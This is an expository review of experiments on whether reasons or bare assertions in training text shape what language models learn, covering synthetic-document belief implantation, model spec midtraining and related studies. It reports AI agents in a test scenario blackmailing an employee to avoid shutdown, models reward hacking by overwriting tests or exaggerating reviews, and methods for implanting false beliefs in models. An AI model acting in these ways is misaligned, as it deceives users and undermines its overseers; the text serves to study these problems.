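# How reasons and bare assertions in training text affect what language models learn

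## Reasons, assertions and the stages of training

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by processing a very large amount of it. Some of this text states something without giving a reason, such as that the shop closes at six, that employees must lock the store room, or that the doctor declined the gift. Other text also explains why. Researchers have begun to test in controlled experiments whether these explanations change what a model learns. The experiments cover the facts a model can recall and use, the behaviour and values it shows, and its skill at reasoning tasks such as mathematics.

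The answer matters in practice because developers now generate training text as well as collect it, and they can choose whether the text they generate includes explanations. The K2 Team (2026) reports in *K2-Horizon*, an account of six openly released models, that it produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the first stage of training alone.

### How a model learns from text

A model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as

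$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $x$ is a sequence of $T$ tokens from the training corpus, $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ for the parameters.

Claims and reasons count the same way in this sum. In the sentence "The bridge is closed because its cables have rusted", both "closed" and "rusted" are tokens to predict. Like all other text, a reason therefore acts on the model by adding tokens to predict and by changing the context from which the model predicts whatever follows. Experiments are needed to show whether the model learns anything from this that it will use elsewhere.

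Training runs through several stages, each starting from the model that the previous stage produced. In pretraining, the longest stage, the largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Midtraining keeps the same objective but uses more carefully chosen text, about 1.9 trillion tokens of it for this model. The term "midtraining" is recent and loose, as *OctoThinker* (2025) points out. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it to mean any phase between pretraining and the later, narrower training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

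In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example conversations or tasks with the desired responses written out. It is still trained to predict tokens, but normally only those in the response. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the score depends only on the outcome, a response with a poor reason and a good result scores as high as one with a good reason and the same result. The order of these last stages varies. In *Olmo 3* (2025), SFT comes first, then tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, then RL. The K2 Team ran RL on its largest model first and finished with SFT.

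### Documents and chat examples

Developers who want to teach a model something specific can write it up as documents or as conversations. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), a model writes thousands of documents that look like ordinary pretraining material and carry a chosen message. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used SDF to implant false facts. They began with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false fact is true. A model then listed types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), proposed specific documents of each type, wrote them, and revised them once. This usually produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which the researchers mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

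SDF is a technique that is often used during midtraining, which is a stage of training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes its midtraining on synthetic documents as mechanically equivalent to SDF. But Slocum and colleagues trained a model on their documents after it had already learned to hold conversations, so their use of SDF was not midtraining in the sense above.

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between a document and a chat example. It uses an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships under a set of rules called the Charter. One document, which has no user or assistant, is a post on a professional network by a fictional auditor. The auditor argues that clerks must apply only the Charter, because otherwise no one could re-run an old decision and check it. In the chat example,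 a harbour employee on the night shift pastes in the details of one voyage and five crews and asks for a single line with no explanation. The assistant answers with the name of one crew, Kest.

In one training example, an assistant chooses a crew called Kest for a voyage. The Charter requires this choice because only Kest has enough skill, but Kest is also the cheapest. The researchers deliberately made both motives lead to the same answer, so a model that learns from the example can't tell which one the assistant acted on. An explanation could settle that, which is one of the main arguments for putting reasons into training text.

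A document can contain a demonstration too. Baines and colleagues generated matched pairs of company memos with the same purpose and audience. In one pair, the first memo describes a tie-breaking rule and what it is for, while the second works through a disputed assignment, with figures for four crews, until the rule determines the winner. Comparing these memos tests a description against a worked example, but doesn't test the effect of including reasons.

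### One rule in five versions

A reason here is text that explains why a claim is true, why a rule exists or why an action is right. A bare assertion is text that states a claim, a rule or a choice without a reason. The table shows an invented rule for a library's AI assistant in the forms the experiments use.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare rule | The library's assistant does not tell one reader what another has borrowed. |
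| Rule with its reason | The library's assistant does not tell one reader what another has borrowed. People borrow books about illness, debt and divorce, and they stop if a neighbour can find out. |
| Rule with sub-rules | The library's assistant does not tell one reader what another has borrowed. This covers titles, due dates and reservations. It applies to spouses and to parents of adult children. |
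| Demonstration | A reader asks which books her husband has out. The assistant replies: "I can't show you his loans, but I can show you yours." |
| Demonstration that states its reason | A reader asks which books her husband has out. The assistant replies: "I can't show you his loans. People borrow books about illness and divorce, and they'd stop if someone at home could look them up. I can show you yours." |

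Suppose a marketing firm asks the assistant for the names of everyone who borrowed a guide to bankruptcy. The firm is not a reader, so the bare rule does not strictly cover the request, and the sub-rules do not help. The reason does cover it, so a model that had learned and applied the reason would refuse. But if a reader's wife asks next, the sub-rule about spouses gives a plainer answer than the reason does. It is therefore not obvious in advance whether adding the reason or the sub-rules would help more.

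The definition does not require a reason to be true or good. One of the training conversations that Slocum and colleagues generated contains the false claim that bakers set the oven to 450°F for cakes (the usual figure is 350°F), supported by remarks about crust, rising times and caramelisation. These remarks still count as reasons. Many of their documents also give reasons for false claims, as they start from a description that includes corroborating reasoning. Their success in implanting false facts is therefore not straightforward evidence about bare assertions.

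### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

Experiments on "reasons" or "reasoning" in training text vary at least four different things.

Some studies compare a rule with and without its rationale. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote several versions of a model spec, a developer's account of how its model should behave. All the versions contain the same five rules, but only some explain the values behind them. The researchers then trained each model on documents about one version.

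Other experiments keep the action the same and vary whether the actor explains it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares sets of transcripts in which Anthropic's model Claude turns down an unethical option. In some sets Claude discusses its ethical obligations at length, and in others it mostly just does the task.

Researchers working on mathematics and code usually compare training on an answer alone with training on an answer and its derivation. A derivation shows step by step how to reach the answer, whereas the reason for a rule explains the rule's purpose. Researchers therefore measure how many new problems a model gets right rather than how it behaves.

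The last contrast is between confident and hedged wording. "Cakes bake at 350°F" and "Cakes probably bake at around 350°F" differ in tone, and neither contains a reason. Slocum and colleagues' results concern directness and apparent authority. They found that models learned a false fact better when the training documents reinforced it directly instead of vaguely. Replacing the fictional experts and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removing them, made no difference.

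A finding on one of these comparisons does not settle the others. Even if worked solutions make a model better at algebra, explained rules may not make it less likely to blackmail someone. Evidence that direct wording helps is not evidence against giving reasons, since a document can do both.

### Reasons in training, in prompts and in private reasoning

A developer could also put the library's reason into the prompt, the text a model receives during use, where it lasts for one conversation and leaves the parameters unchanged. Slocum and colleagues compared prompting and training as ways to give the model Llama 3.3 70B false facts. A well-written prompt got the model to use a false fact in practical tasks, much as training on documents did. But when the researchers told the model to question what it had been taught and answer from first principles, the prompted version gave up the false fact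 far more often than the trained one. How a reason works in a prompt is therefore weak evidence of how it would work in training, and vice versa.

The routes can also be combined. To get transcripts with better reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt, for instance that the model should think carefully about the role of AI agents and oppose deception. They collected the responses, deleted the instruction, and trained on the remaining text. The trained model therefore learned from reasons that the instruction had elicited, although the instruction itself was not in the training data.

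Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is working text that comes before the answer and that a user may never read. Kutasov and colleagues compared datasets in which this feature was off, and they use "reasoning" to mean the explanation addressed to the user. Li and colleagues trained on example conversations both with and without a chain of thought. So "trained on reasoning" can refer to training on a chain of thought or on explanations addressed to the user.

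A reason in a model's chain of thought may not determine what the model does next. Baines and colleagues saw models quote the Charter word for word while thinking, use it to narrow down the options, and then choose the cheapest crew anyway. They could not tell whether the models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

### The agentic misalignment evaluation

Several of the experiments measure behaviour with the agentic misalignment evaluation, a set of fictional workplace scenarios that Anthropic made public in 2025. The model acts as a company's email agent, with a goal and a set of messages from which it can infer that the company plans to replace it or shut it down. The messages also give it a harmful way to prevent this. In one scenario, the agent's goal is to serve American interests, and an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the system with his superiors' approval.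 Other emails show that Kyle is having an affair. The model counts as misaligned if it threatens to expose him unless he cancels the wipe, but not if it complies.

Researchers run such scenarios many times and report how often the model takes the harmful option. Kutasov and colleagues average this rate over three scenarios, which involve blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. They call these honeypots because each contains a planted temptation. Li and colleagues mention other harmful acts, such as leaking company data and endangering an employee.

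The evaluation is useful here because it differs so much from the chat examples that make up most alignment training. The model has to handle long material and tools and discover the opportunity for harm by itself, and it gives something up by declining. A percentage means little outside its own study, since Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22% on the average of three honeypots, while the open models Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B started at 68% and 54% in the experiments of Li and colleagues. Small details also affect the scores. Claude misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had some other name. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model takes the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories tend to go. If they are right, a lower score may partly reflect a change in what the model expects of AI characters. The evaluation also can't rank two methods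 that both bring the rate close to zero, as happened in some of the larger runs by Li and colleagues.

### Held-out tests, ablations and the problem of length

A held-out test checks a model on material its training left out. The Charter has seven clauses that can decide which crew gets a voyage. Baines and colleagues put all seven in their documents, but built the fine-tuning examples so that only five determined the answer. They held out the other two, and the model's performance on those shows whether the documents taught something that the examples did not. Researchers call a test out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from the training examples, as the email scenarios differ from short chats.

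Kutasov and colleagues used a six-step procedure to write conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma. They then ran ablations, in which they removed one step and repeated the experiment. With the full procedure, the misalignment rate after training was 1%. Without the step that improves the user's question, it was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrites its answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for the model, it was 19%. The final step clearly mattered, but a rewritten answer may have better reasons, a different tone, more detail and sounder advice all at once, and researchers can't tell from the ablation which of these lowered the rate.

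Experiments on reasons have a version of this problem because adding a reason makes the text longer. The bare library rule has 12 words and the explained one has 29. If one model is trained on a thousand copies of the bare rule and another on a thousand copies of the explained one, the second gets more than twice as much text about borrowing records. If the researcher equalises the total number of words instead, the rule itself appears about 2.4 times as often in the first model's training text. The explanation also brings in new topics (illness, debt, neighbours), and some of these might improve the model's behaviour even if nothing connected them to the rule.

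A length-matched control reduces the problem by adding the same amount of other text to the bare version. This is why the sub-rule version in the table has 29 words. Li and colleagues expanded the rules in one version of their specs into sub-rules until it was as long as the explained version, and they trained the models on equal numbers of tokens. Explained rules generalised better than bare ones, but so did rules with added sub-rules. Without that control, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of explanation.

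Baines and colleagues trained their control models on the same number of tokens about unrelated subjects, which equalises the amount of training but not the exposure to the topic. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of their measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, though transcripts with more reasoning may still be longer. Variety is a further difficulty, because explanations give a writer more to vary than a bare rule does. Slocum and colleagues fixed the number of documents at 40,000 and found that more varied documents made models much better at applying an implanted fact in indirectly related tasks, but hardly changed their answers to direct questions.

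A stricter control would pair each rule with the reason for a different rule. This would remove the connection between rule and reason while keeping length, topics and variety nearly the same. Li and colleagues did not include such a control among the three specs they compared.

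## What models learn from statements without reasons

To find out what a reason adds, researchers first need to know what a model learns from a statement without one. A model trained on many versions of the sentence "The library's assistant speaks only Welsh" might only get better at reproducing that sentence, or it might start answering readers in Welsh. To answer in Welsh, the model has to apply what it learned from statements about an assistant to a conversation with a reader. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the statement isn't in the prompt when the model uses it.

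### Statements set against examples

In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) ran an early test of what a model learns when statements and examples in its training data conflict. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat, a small conversational model, on conversations in which users asked how to deal with a problem. If the problem was with an object, such as a broken chair, the assistant began with "Sure" and gave advice. If it was with a body part, such as an infected ear, the assistant began with "Sorry" and refused. The training data also included statements that the assistant should answer questions about certain other body parts, which never came up in the conversations. A model that generalised from the conversations would refuse questions about those body parts, while one that followed the statements would answer them.

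For each run the researchers picked four body parts and four objects at random and inserted them into 200 phrasings written by GPT-4. Half of the statements called for advice and half for refusal, so a general drift towards either answer would cancel out. They then compared this model with one trained on the conversations alone:

$$\text{effect} = s\left(\log\frac{P_{\text{both}}(\text{Sure})}{P_{\text{both}}(\text{Sorry})} - \log\frac{P_{\text{conv}}(\text{Sure})}{P_{\text{conv}}(\text{Sorry})}\right)$$

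Here $P_{\text{both}}$ is the probability under the model trained on conversations and statements, $P_{\text{conv}}$ is the probability under the model trained on conversations only, and $s$ is $+1$ if the statement calls for advice and $-1$ if it calls for refusal. A positive effect means the statements moved the model toward the behavior they called for.

Over 20 runs the effect averaged 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94), so the statements had a small influence. An effect of 0.58 multiplies the odds of "Sure" by about 1.8. The model trained only on conversations typically gave "Sure" a probability of 1% when the question was about a body part. Multiplying the odds by 1.8 raises that to just under 2%, though Meinke and Evans give 3%. They say an effect of this size would have little practical consequence.

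A larger model might have responded more strongly to the statements, so the researchers tested models of several sizes on a second task, writing short profiles of schoolteachers. In the examples, about 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and about 80% of those from African countries were women. Half of the experiments reversed this pattern. The statements then claimed that nearly all the teachers in a country missing from the examples, such as Italy, were of the sex that was less common in the examples from that continent. The effect was 0.31 for a version of GPT-3 with 0.4 billion parameters and 0.52 for one with 175 billion, so a model more than 400 times as large responded less than twice as strongly. The two Llama-2 models responded more strongly than any GPT-3 model, and the smaller of them (1.46) responded more strongly than the larger (0.99).

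The model may only have learned that the word "female" tends to occur near the word "Italy". Meinke and Evans tested this in several ways. In one test, they replaced "male" and "female", the words the model had to produce, with "men" and "women" in the statements. The effect fell to 0.35 for the largest GPT-3 model and 1.06 for Llama-2 7B. In another, they wrote statements that named only a country's largest cities and then asked for a teacher from the country. The effect fell to 0.22 for the GPT-3 model and 0.45 for Llama-2 7B. Shared words therefore probably account for part of the original effect but not all of it. The experiments couldn't show whether a model retrieves the statement while answering or had already inferred the consequence during training.

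This was a hard test for bare assertions because examples in the same training data contradicted them. It measured how far a statement can move a model away from the pattern those examples show.

### Documents that describe a behaviour

Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, used far more text and no opposing examples. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task while defeating its purpose, for instance by overwriting the test that was supposed to check a program. The researchers generated two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude, one describing a world in which Claude never reward hacks and the other a world in which it does so whenever it can. Neither set contains an example of Claude reward hacking.

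They trained each of several models three times through one of the two sets, which contain 92 million and 150 million tokens. The models then carried out office tasks that offered some temptation to cheat, such as writing an enthusiastic review of a phone from its specifications. Another model judged whether they had cheated, in this case by exaggerating the phone's features or playing down its problems. The table gives the cheating rates for the two most capable models.

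| Model | Before training | After "never hacks" documents | After "always hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku (base model) | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

Smaller models mostly moved in the same directions, with two exceptions. The "always" documents did not raise the rate in the second-largest model, and the researchers could not explain why. The "never" documents did not lower it in the smallest model, which had trouble staying on the task.

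Both sets mention reward hacking and machine learning about equally often, so exposure to the vocabulary can't explain why one set raised the rate and the other lowered it. The sets differ in what they claim about Claude. This result is better evidence that descriptions can change behavior than the medical experiment is, because the models had to act on the descriptions in tasks that looked nothing like the documents.

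But the descriptions included some explanation. Hu and colleagues built the "always" documents around a list of facts, including that Claude wants above all to maximise its reward and that reward hacking is the most efficient way to do so. Together, these two facts explain why Claude would cheat. The "never" documents likewise present following the user's intent as the most efficient route to reward. Hu and colleagues did not train a model on the claim about Claude's behaviour alone, so their results can't separate the effect of the claim from that of the explanation.

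The background also seems to have had its own influence. In the largest model, the share of responses whose private notes included reasoning about maximising reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after the "always" documents, but it also rose to 2.2% after the "never" documents. Hu and colleagues think the second increase happened because some of the "never" documents recommend obedience as a way to get more reward. After those documents, the model cheated less but reasoned about reward more, which is roughly what one would expect if it had learned the reason along with the rule.

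The "always" documents also made Haiku more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear about politics. With the documents, it tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% without them. These figures come from models with little further training, and more realistic later training removed or greatly weakened most of the effects. The team describes the work as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

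### How deeply a model absorbs a false fact

A change of a few percentage points shows that some text influenced a model, but not whether the model treats the text's claims as true. Slocum and colleagues devised tests of what they call belief depth, where a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as if the claim were true. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, ranging from plausible events after the model's training data ended to blatant errors such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

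Some of the tests check whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. A model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Other tests check whether the model keeps to the fact when challenged. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the error in a passage that contained the fact, or had a second model argue with it for four turns. The last group of tests examines the numerical activity inside the model. The researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by this activity, and checked whether it classified the implanted facts as true or false.

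Training on documents worked well on the first two kinds of test, except with the blatant errors. Models partly learned even those. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length, although it was prompted to look for contradictions with other things it had learned.

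The probes gave more mixed results. An ordinary probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most implanted facts as true. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all the false events dated after the model's training data and three of the five dated before it. These two kinds of false fact were the most plausible.

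The probability that the untrained model gave to the false answer explained around 60% of the variation in how well it learned the false fact. A model thus learns a claim much more easily when it already considers that claim fairly likely, with or without an explanation.

The documents in this study include corroborating reasoning, so the results indicate the combined effect of assertion and support. Slocum and colleagues did vary other features of the documents. They started with poor documents that contradicted the intended story in places, referred to it vaguely and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had Claude repair one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents consistent and stating the claims more directly both helped a lot, while making the documents look realistic helped much less. Plain expository text that directly stated the false fact also worked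 less well than varied documents with the same total number of tokens. That result is about format, since the researchers did not compare expository text that argued for the fact with expository text that merely stated it.

### How many statements it takes

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents about a fact. Models usually began to accept the fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For blatant errors, acceptance kept increasing with more documents. For plausible facts, the researchers could use far fewer documents if they repeated them to keep the total amount of training the same. The range therefore partly reflects how much training a fact needs rather than how many different documents it needs.

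Teaching a model a new fact would take far fewer resources if the model accepted it from a single sentence. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a model to do this. They put a one-sentence false fact, enclosed in a special tag, before each training document. After training, they put a new false fact in the tag, such as that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and asked questions where it was relevant. They counted how often the model acted on the fact, and how often it did so without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it.

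One experiment trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts and varied the number of documents about each. The table shows how the model then handled 80 facts that were not in its training.

| How the model handles a new fact in the prompt | No training | 1 document per training fact | 10 documents | 100 documents | 500 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on it | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
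| Acts on it without citing the prompt | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

(The text accompanying these figures gives 0.08 as the result for one document per fact, but the table gives it for the original model.) The figures measure whether a habit of accepting facts from the tag carries over to new ones, not the share of trained facts that the model believed. They therefore don't conflict with Slocum and colleagues needing thousands of documents.

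Sutradhar and Roger found that writing more about the same facts only modestly improved how often the model acted on new facts, while adding different training facts helped much more. With 100 documents per fact, the model acted on new facts in simple questions at a rate of 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. These new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower for false facts from two public datasets.

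When the tag contains a one-sentence fact without support, the model tends to make some up. In one of the published responses, it cited invented authorities for the false fact and dismissed the true account as outdated. It may well have learned to do this from the training documents, some of which elaborate on their fact with supporting detail. The model also gave way more often than one trained on thousands of documents about a single fact when a user insisted that reliable sources contradicted the claim. But training on a single false fact damaged a model's ability to tell real people and places from invented ones, while the tag method left most of that ability intact.

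### Whether the source matters

A reader given no reason for a claim may still accept it because of who makes it, and language models might learn to do something similar. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) argued that a model can pick up during training which texts tend to be reliable, and then learn more from those texts than from others.

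Slocum and colleagues looked for this effect in their false facts. They had Claude make several versions of a finished set of documents that differed mainly in how credible they looked. Making the people and institutions in them famous, fictional or absent made no real difference, but replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some of the tests. The drop was clearest on a test that gives the model highly technical descriptions of the true and false worlds. A model trained on everyday language might struggle with that test for reasons unrelated to trust. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, and the researchers say they can't tell which change was responsible.

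The two findings are compatible. Within each version, all the documents had the same kind of source and supported the same fact, so no version contained a reputable institute and an anonymous post that disagreed. Distinguishing between such sources would therefore have done little to improve the model's predictions. A model may learn to distinguish them only if some kinds of text predict the rest of its training data better than others.

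Meinke and Evans tested something like this. To some of their training sets they added statements that the examples confirmed, which gave the model evidence that statements in this data were accurate. In the task about teachers, this strengthened the effect of the other statements in all six models, for instance from 0.31 to 0.61 in the smallest GPT-3 model and from 0.52 to 0.64 in the largest. In the medical task, the effect fell from 0.58 to 0.42, but the difference was well within the margin of error. A track record of accurate statements may thus help a little, at least in some settings.

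Sources do matter when the competing claims are all in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models that received contradictory information from different sources consistently preferred the more credible source, even when they could decline to answer. The preferences they stated when asked directly often differed from the ones they acted on. So a model can use a source's credibility to choose between claims in its prompt without necessarily having learned more from credible sources during training.

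### Confident and hedged wording

How a claim is phrased may matter even if its source does not. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested ten features of writing about animal welfare and concluded that writers who want to influence models should assert a position rather than merely describe a scene. This advice contrasts assertion with description, so it does not by itself mean that assertions work better than reasons.

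They wrote 1,000 pairs of passages on 100 topics, with 100 pairs for each of ten features. The two passages in a pair have the same subject and are meant to differ in only one feature. In a pair about hedging, one passage begins "There appears to be an animal possibly trapped in the ventilation shaft", and the other begins "There is an animal trapped in the ventilation shaft". For each feature, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages with the feature and another copy on the 100 passages without it. They did this for two models, Llama 3.2 1B and the larger Mistral 7B, using five random seeds, which change random elements of training such as the order of the passages. This made 200 training runs in total.

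To measure a model's stance they used 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. One answer favours animal welfare, and the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. The answers use almost the same vocabulary about animals, so a model can't prefer one just because it has become used to words like "suffering". For each answer the researchers computed the average log-probability per token,

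$$\ell(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t \mid \text{question}, w_{<t}),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The preference score is $\ell$ for the pro-welfare answer minus $\ell$ for the other one, averaged over the 50 questions. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature than after training on passages without it.

| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
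|---|---|---|
| High certainty ("conclusively confirmed") | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative adjectives | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Present events, not distant past | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | not significant |
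| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

The five largest effects on Llama were all smaller on Mistral, and three of them were no longer statistically significant. Brazilek and Dunn suggest that 100 passages are barely enough to change a model of that size.

Before this training, both models already preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Llama's score was 0.774, meaning that a typical token in the pro-welfare answer was about 2.2 times as probable as one in the alternative. Most of the training then lowered Llama's score, and by the paper's figures only four of its twenty training conditions ended above the starting point. Certainty has the largest effect in the table, but the score fell after both kinds of passage, to 0.688 after the confident ones and 0.496 after the tentative ones. Confident wording reduced the score less here, but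 it did not make the model more favourable to animals than before. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge this and connect it with evidence that values acquired in midtraining can fade in later training. Most of the Mistral runs ended at or slightly above their starting point of 0.594.

The results for certainty and hedging are also hard to reconcile. Both features contrast confident with tentative wording, and the sample passages for both report whether an animal is in a shaft. The two effects are similar in size on Llama, but on Mistral, removing the hedges raised the score by 0.095 while adding certainty raised it by only 0.013. Something particular to the passages may contribute to this difference. The five seeds can't rule that out, because every run for a given condition used the same 100 passages.

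It is also unclear whether these models learned a position because the text asserted one. "There is an animal trapped in the ventilation shaft" takes no position on how people should treat animals. Brazilek and Dunn mention another possible explanation. The pro-welfare answers in their test tend to use slightly more direct sentences, while the others contain more concessions, so a model trained on hedged text might favour the others simply because they sound like its training data. The researchers had found a similar problem in an earlier experiment, where moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to strongly affect how well a model predicted text about animal welfare, but these effects almost disappeared once both passages in a pair contained the same welfare-related words.

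None of the ten comparisons adds an argument to one passage and leaves it out of the other. The passages are only about 140 characters long, which leaves little room for one. In the example printed for moral vocabulary, both versions give a reason. One says that people have a moral duty to get trapped animals out, "as neglecting them constitutes a form of cruelty", and the other says that there is a protocol for it, "as leaving them increases obstruction and contamination risk". This pair therefore compares a moral reason with a practical one. If the other pairs are similar, the effect of moral vocabulary could partly come from better-chosen reasons.

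The study does support narrower advice about wording, that hedging can weaken what a model learns from a short text. Slocum and colleagues similarly found, with a much larger model and much longer documents, that direct reinforcement works better than vague reinforcement. Testing whether assertion works better than reasoning would require a third version of each passage that argues for its conclusion in equally confident language. Li and colleagues made that kind of comparison for rules.

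### Beliefs that the text never states

The training texts discussed so far all state what the model is supposed to learn. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can acquire a belief that its training text only implies. They took their hypothesis from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, whose cognitive model underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a person's reactions to everyday events come from a few core beliefs about themselves, such as that they are incapable or unlovable. These beliefs also shape what the person notices, how they explain events and whether they try.

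The researchers had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who believes they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or who believes the opposite of one of these. In an invented example, a person who feels incapable might say "There goes the morning, I've messed it up again", while a person who feels capable might say "Fine, I'll walk to the next stop". Each of the six beliefs had about 343 reactions. Automatic checks rejected any reaction that named the belief or explained the speaker's thinking, so the training text contained few stated beliefs and few reasons.

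The researchers trained ten models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, on the reactions for one belief at a time. They then tested the models on a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. The reply to which the model assigns the highest average log-probability counts as its choice. The main analysis used only kinds of questions that were absent from training, such as what the speaker would do or why an event had happened. On these, the share of replies that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7%, the level expected by chance, to between 31% and 41%.

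Among the replies with the right tone, the trained belief accounted for 46% to 52%, where an equal split among the three beliefs of that tone would give 33%. A model that had just become gloomier or more cheerful would have moved towards all three negative beliefs or all three positive ones. Training three of the models on neutral reactions to the same events did not reproduce the shift. The separation between beliefs was imperfect, since models trained on "unlovable" moved further towards "worthless". Clinicians who rated the replies also confused these two beliefs most often.

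The training also changed behaviour outside the questionnaire. The researchers gave the models factual questions with "I don't know" as one of the options. Models trained on "incapable" chose it about three to six times as often as models trained on "capable", counting only questions that both versions could answer correctly when that option was not offered. None of the training reactions had required them to give a fact of this kind.

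How the text was presented also mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies in a conversation, 16.5 when the same sentences appeared as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Text that only reports a reaction can therefore pass on the belief behind it, though less strongly than replies in the model's own voice.

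The shift is limited evidence of a change in belief, because much of what the model learned was a general tendency to say that kind of thing in any situation. Wu and colleagues measured how much Llama-3.1-8B favoured each reply when the prompt was only "Say something", and subtracted this from the reply's score in the actual situation. The shift then fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief.

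Some of the training sentences might still have made the belief so easy to infer that they were close to stating it. To test this, Wu and colleagues had two language models rate, on a seven-point scale, how easily a reader could infer the belief from each sentence. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on either the easier or the harder half. The harder half produced a shift 4.3 points smaller overall, but it also had less effect on questions of the kind used in training. The belief spread from these to the other questions in about the same proportion. The ratio of the shift on the other questions to the shift on the trained kind was 0.97 times as large for the harder half as for the easier half (95% interval 0.76 to 1.35).

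The easier sentences were also more emotional. When the researchers matched the two halves for emotional intensity, the figure rose to 1.44 (1.17 to 1.84), so the belief spread proportionally further from the sentences that revealed it less. Even the harder sentences contained some clues, with average ratings between 2.2 and 3.2. The researchers ran this comparison on only one of the ten models.

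## Documents that explain rules compared with documents that list them

Each sentence that Wu and colleagues used came from a speaker with one particular belief. The examples of good behaviour that developers train models on rarely point so clearly to a single motive. The assistant that chose the crew called Kest, for example, might have been following the Charter or saving money. Li and colleagues suspect that alignment training can fail in unfamiliar situations partly because the examples underspecify what the model should learn.

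The proposed remedy is model spec midtraining. Before the model trains on example conversations, it trains on synthetic documents that discuss its spec, including any reasons the spec contains. The documents are meant to teach the model what the spec requires and why, and the conversations then teach it to act accordingly.

### One set of preferences, two explanations

Li and colleagues first tried the method on a deliberately trivial example. They fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant prefers ordinary American supermarket cheeses, such as cream cheese, mild cheddar and Monterey Jack, to European ones such as Brie, Roquefort and Stilton. Someone might make these choices because they want food to be affordable, because they favour American products, or because they happen to like those cheeses and have no wider principle.

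The researchers wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences. One justifies the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

The tests covered other subjects. The copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the pro-American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds.

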